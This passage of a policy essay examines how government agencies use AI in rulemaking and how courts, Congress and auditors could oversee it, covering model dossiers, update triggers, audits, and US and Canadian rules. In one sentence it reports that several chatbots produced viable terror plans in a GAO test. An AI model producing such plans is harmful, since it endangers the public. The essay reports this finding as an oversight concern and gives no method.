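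Congress would be safer with its own contracts and experts. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions. Its audit office, GAO, can still examine products that the executive buys. FedScoop reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced viable terror plans in a GAO test. But in November 2026 Democratic senators questioned whether Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead GAO, would stand up to the White House.

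## Rules that keep people in charge of the tools

Legislators had trouble overseeing expert agencies long before AI. Caputo traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because neither it nor the courts could regulate the railways quickly or expertly enough. The commission's specialists could, but outsiders found their work hard to judge. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs expertise to handle new technology, but the more it has, the harder it is for courts, legislators and voters to tell whether it is serving them. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," as the Supreme Court deliberated over a technical air pollution case in the 1980s.

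American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records, publish information and give reasons. A judge who can't tell whether an agency is right about the chemistry can still check that it answered the main objections. But the requirements accumulated, and companies with good lawyers learned to use them to delay or weaken rules. Agencies began to write for judges instead of the public, which helps explain the 200-page preamble to the soot standard. The requirements made individual decisions easier to review but made government as a whole slower and harder to understand.

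The Supreme Court has tried to restore accountability by simplifying government. In 2024 it ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law, and in June 2026 it overturned the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees that the public needs to know who is responsible, but thinks the Court is giving up expertise just when climate change, pandemics and AI make it more necessary. Caputo would instead keep complex agencies and make them easier to inspect, with AI tools for their overseers and three legal changes that would open the agencies' own AI to scrutiny.

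An earlier paper, Caputo (2025), used administrative law to examine when officials should delegate work to AI. This law has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them, and officials face a similar problem with AI whose decisions they can't understand.

### A dossier on each AI system

Caputo would have agencies compile a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they adopt and will rely on to write rules or decide cases. For a tool that recommends decisions on disability claims, the dossier would cover the training data, how often the tool is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for some groups of claimants. It would also describe attempts to make the tool fail, any faults that remain, and how the agency will notice when the tool goes out of date. For instance, a model trained on claims from before the pandemic may misjudge people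 with long COVID. A log would record every change to the system, and a named official would be responsible for it. If the supplier kept something secret, the agency would have to say what and why.

The entry on the tool's role may be the most useful. The agency would report whether a person reviews all, some or none of the tool's recommendations, and whether reviewers use their power to disagree. This would help show, from what officials do, whether the tool is assisting them or deciding for them. The White House's "principal basis" test depends largely on how an agency describes its own process. The figures would still need interpreting, because the Los Angeles caseworkers often rejected their chatbot's suggestions without being able to tell which ones were wrong.

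The dossier would be part of the official record of a decision, so a claimant could go to court over a missing or inadequate test. If a supplier objected to disclosure, the judge and the claimant's experts could review its documents in confidence. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. The amount of paperwork would depend on the stakes, and a tool that only sorts incoming mail would need very little.

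### When an update changes the rule

Amending a regulation normally requires notice and comment, but if a supplier updates the agency's model, the agency may start deciding cases differently without amending anything. Suppose the model recommends approving 52% of disability claims before an update and 44% afterwards. If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, the model would recommend refusing about 8,000 more of them.

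Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" is meant to catch such updates. The agency would set thresholds in advance. If an update crossed one, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. If the update effectively replaced the legal standard, the agency would have to follow the full procedure for amending a rule. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that judges may not demand more procedure for some kinds of rule change than the statute requires, but Caputo argues that such an update does amend the rule, so the existing procedure already applies.

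An update can change who is approved without changing the overall approval rate. The rate might stay at 52% while 5,000 more people with long COVID are refused and 5,000 more with back injuries are approved. The trigger therefore also covers changes in a model's reasoning, its effects on different groups and its basic design. An agency could detect many of these changes by running the old and new versions on the same few thousand past claims and having staff examine the cases where the results differ.

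### Courts that defer to audits

Judges cannot evaluate a language model themselves, and asking an agency to explain its AI's output may only produce a convincing explanation, whether or not it is true. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had tested, documented and monitored its AI to a set standard, and whether someone independent had confirmed this. If so, the court would presume the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not just by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

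Much would depend on who does the audits. Caputo suggests combining units inside each agency, outside bodies such as GAO and the agencies' inspectors general, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. An internal unit may share its colleagues' blind spots. The central office might be part of OMB, which works for the president, and its audits would help protect that president's rules from lawsuits. GAO answers to Congress, but it would need more technical staff.

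One objection is that dossiers and audits would add another layer of procedure to a system that already has too many. Caputo replies that one audit can serve many decisions, and that checking work generally takes less effort than producing it. Suppose an audit takes 400 hours and the agency uses the tool in 20 rulemakings a year. The audit then adds 20 hours per rule. But if the supplier replaces the model every three months and each version needs a full audit, that rises to 80 hours. The agency could keep an old version for longer, but it would then fall behind the companies it regulates. Caputo accepts that the proposal will have failed if the effort of auditing grows in step with the complexity of the systems.

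### Displayed reasons and real ones

Caputo argued in an essay that AI could make bureaucracy easier to scrutinise. In an August 2026 reply, Broughel objected that this assumes "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used", an objection that even a perfect dossier would not answer. If the displayed and actual reasoning differ, outsiders who bring their own AI will be studying a justification instead of the decision.

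Jones and Ünel similarly write in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies essentially finish a rule before they take comments, then use the final version to protect it from lawsuits. Caputo's own article gives much the same account of how agencies write. The two sides therefore disagree less about how agencies behave now than about how they would behave if outsiders also had AI.

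Caputo replied that overseers could use AI too. The article describes a system that would let congressional staff ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the conclusion would change if they were different. Suppose an agency repeals a safety rule, saying it costs more than it saves. A committee using such a system might find that this is true only if a life is valued at less than $3 million, although the agency used $12 million in its last three rules. Whatever its real motive, the agency would have to defend the lower value or find a better reason for the repeal.

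This would make a weak pretext harder to defend, but it would not reveal the motive. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an agency can defend either choice with honest numbers, and analysing the record won't show that its head had promised the result to a donor. Legislators may also not want to supervise agencies, and Caputo acknowledges that AI can't make Congress do so if its members would rather blame agencies for unpopular decisions. The reply to Broughel also concedes that greater capability may not bring accountability and that legal reforms are probably necessary. Broughel has the stronger case on this point, but that is not a reason to deny overseers the tools.

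Prompts may be better evidence of motive than published reasons. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. The public learned of this through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, according to Government Executive. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could just as easily have a model ignore every comment that mentions race. Such an instruction would reveal more about the agency's aims than the preamble. But officials who knew their prompts would become public might word them more carefully, or make the decision by phone beforehand.

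### Working rules for an office

Caputo's legal proposals need action by Congress or the courts, but a manager can adopt simpler rules now. As already described, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends using AI only where checking its output takes less effort than doing the task, and producing no more than staff can properly review. It also recommends showing reviewers the prompts behind any output, so that a reviewer who sees that a colleague asked for "the benefits of repeal" will know to ask about the costs. Ascher also suggests asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words, since conflicting answers are a sign of uncertainty.

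Agencies should also disclose how they use AI. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that US law already requires this when an agency relies on AI to make a rule. Courts have long made agencies explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. By the same logic, an agency should have to explain how it chose and prompted a language model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. Ascher and Lewis note that DOGE's plan gave a person only 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to cut regulation.

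Members of the public can also ask for this information. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists 11 questions that the legal group Governing for Impact put to the US government's personnel office in a comment on a proposed rule. The questions included which product the office used, what staff typed into it, what it produced, how staff checked the results and whether outsiders were involved. Ascher is not certain that the law requires agencies to disclose every use, but thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure.

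However, agencies have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Jones and Ünel expect courts to pay little attention to AI use if the final rule is well reasoned on its face, but they warn that a judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may rule against it after learning that it relied on AI. Dooling notes in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that AI-written text can pass undetected, so an agency that hides its use is unlikely to be caught.

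Legislatures, auditors and courts should get AI tools before the agencies they oversee, or at least at the same time, so that they can keep up with reviewing the agencies' output. They need their own tools because an agency's AI guide to its proposals could play up the benefits and play down the costs. Caputo proposes that GAO and Congress's other support bodies develop such tools. Staff should also regularly do some of the work without AI, so that they can still check the tool and manage without it.

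### American and Canadian rules

Governments already require some of this. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to have someone who did not help develop the AI review their assessment of it. The official who accepts the risk must sign. Agencies must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements.

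Canada's main rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, described here as amended in 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive sorts systems into four levels of impact, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

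The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) require departments to publish their impact assessment before they launch a system. At every impact level except the lowest, departments also need a review by outside specialists and have to publish at least a summary of its findings, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

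| Working rule | Failure it prevents | Nearest US requirement | Nearest Canadian requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI only where checking is cheaper than doing | Staff approve what they cannot verify | Testing before use | Testing before use |
| Cap output at review capacity | Staff sign without reading | Human oversight, without a cap | Human decision at higher levels, without a cap |
| Keep the prompts | Loaded questions go unnoticed | Documentation of the system and its use | Records of the system's decisions |
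| Disclose use | Nobody knows what to challenge | Annual public list of AI uses | Published assessment, and usually notice to those affected |
| Give overseers tools first | Output outgrows scrutiny | None | Right to test the system and bring in outside auditors |
| Rehearse without the tool | Staff cannot check the tool or replace it | Plan to stop using a failing system | Plan for outages at higher levels |

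The two governments also differ on when an update requires a new assessment. OMB calls for one after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This is close to Caputo's trigger, except that the agency doesn't have to announce the change. Treasury Board of Canada requires a new assessment when a system's functions or scope change, and on a regular schedule. Under the Canadian rule, a retrained model that does the same job might not be reassessed until the next scheduled review.

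Neither set of rules fits rulemaking well. Canada's rules cover decisions about particular people and businesses, not the writing of general regulations. The American requirements for high-impact AI probably don't apply to a tool that only sorts comments, because its output would not be the principal basis for a decision. OMB states that its memo creates no rights for the public. Caputo's dossier, by contrast, would give people something to enforce in court.

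### 50,000 comments on a safety rule

To see how the working rules might fit together, imagine an agency that proposes automatic brakes for every warehouse forklift and receives 50,000 comments. AI makes such numbers more likely. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in demand for a public service. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. The paper finds that obstacles such as fees are the fastest way for governments to deter such surges, but they often make access less equal. A fee would be a poor choice for the forklift proposal because it could deter forklift drivers, and the agency needs to hear from them.

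Before publishing the proposal, the agency tests its sorting tool on an old rulemaking in which staff had identified 200 significant comments. Ascher suggests this kind of test. The tool has to find at least 196 of the 200 comments, and an official from another part of the agency signs the result. The published proposal names the model and includes the instructions the model will receive.

When the comments arrive, ordinary software sets aside 38,000 copies of campaign letters. Staff read one copy of each letter and anything the senders added. That leaves 12,000 distinct comments. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or more than three months for the six staff, who have 600 hours a month between them. The tool flags 2,000 comments that seem to contain a fact, cost, hazard or legal argument that the agency has to consider, and staff read all of these in about 333 hours.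 They spend another 100 hours on 600 comments chosen at random from the 10,000 unflagged ones. To limit automation bias, they judge each of these before they see the tool's assessment.

The agency decides from this sample whether to keep using the tool. If staff find one significant point that the flagged comments didn't raise, they add it to their list and search for similar comments. If they find two, an error rate of one in 300, they stop using the tool and read the remaining comments themselves, which takes about two and a half months. The official who orders them to stop works outside the team that has to meet the deadline.

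The sample will usually catch a tool that misses many new points, but it can overlook a few errors. If 100 of the unflagged comments each contain a different new point, there is a 98% chance that staff will find at least two and halt the tool. With 50 such comments the chance is about 80%, and with ten it is only 12%. The agency could find more of the missed comments by publishing how the tool classified each one and giving people two weeks to object. If the tool had not flagged a driver's warning about wet floors, the driver could then ask a person to read it.

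Suppose the comments raise 450 distinct points. A model could draft all the replies in an hour, but reviewing each one properly takes two hours, so the office approves no more than 300 a month. Engineers write the replies on braking distances themselves, because checking the model's calculations would take as long as doing them. The model drafts replies to simpler questions, such as whether the rule covers hired forklifts, but staff write one in ten of these unaided to stay in practice.

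The engineer responsible for each subject signs the replies on it, and the head of the comment team signs the sampling results. The head of the agency signs the rule and a statement of where staff used AI. GAO receives the comments, classifications and prompts at the same time as the agency's staff, and examines them with another supplier's model. If the tool passes, the agency still saves about two and a half months of reading.

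### How long the rules would last

Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI that sacrifice value invite evasion and may serve only as stopgaps. The rule about checking is the least vulnerable to these problems, because it forbids only uses that save no effort. Keeping prompts takes almost no storage, but it may embarrass officials, so some will probably delete what they can.

The cap on output is much more vulnerable, because keeping it means giving up more as models improve. The forklift agency can approve 300 replies a month whether its model is mediocre or nearly perfect. If the random sample turned up nothing in ten rulemakings in a row, a manager could reasonably ask why staff still spend 100 hours on it. The agency could shrink the sample as evidence accumulates, which would save staff time and reduce the temptation to break the rule. But staff would then read less each year and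 lose practice at spotting what the tool misses, unless they kept up their rehearsals.

Agencies have several ways to avoid the existing rules. OMB exempts limited pilots from its minimum requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive one that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to justify each waiver in public and renew it every year, which should discourage careless use. An agency can more easily avoid the requirements by deciding that its AI is not the principal basis for a decision, as several did when they relabelled uses in 2025. A new administration can also change the rules, as happened when OMB's 2025 memo replaced the Biden administration's version after about a year.

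Agencies have less reason than companies to police themselves. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told a panel, according to Government Executive, that a company will lose sales if its product gets worse after it replaces workers with AI, while a public agency faces no such check. If an agency sorts public comments badly, the harm falls on people outside it, such as a driver whose warning nobody read.

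Caputo's audits have an advantage here, because an agency that complies gets a rule that is harder to overturn. Even a manager in a hurry therefore has a reason to keep the dossier. That reason is weaker if Jones and Ünel are right about the courts, because an agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI may get much of the same protection without an audit. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a signed statement about AI use in every final rule, including rules written without AI, so that officials would have to lie in writing to conceal it.
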